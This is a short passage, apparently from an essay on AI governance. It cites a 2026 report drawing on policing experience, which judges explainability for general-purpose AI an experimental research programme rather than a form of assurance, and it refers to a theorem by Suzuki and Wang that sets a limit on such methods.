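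*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on experience in policing, reaches a conclusion close to Suzuki and Wang's from these practical difficulties alone. It describes explainability for general-purpose AI as an experimental research programme, not a means of assurance, and says it is unavailable for proprietary commercial models. Better methods and more access to models could reduce these obstacles, but not the limit the theorem proves.
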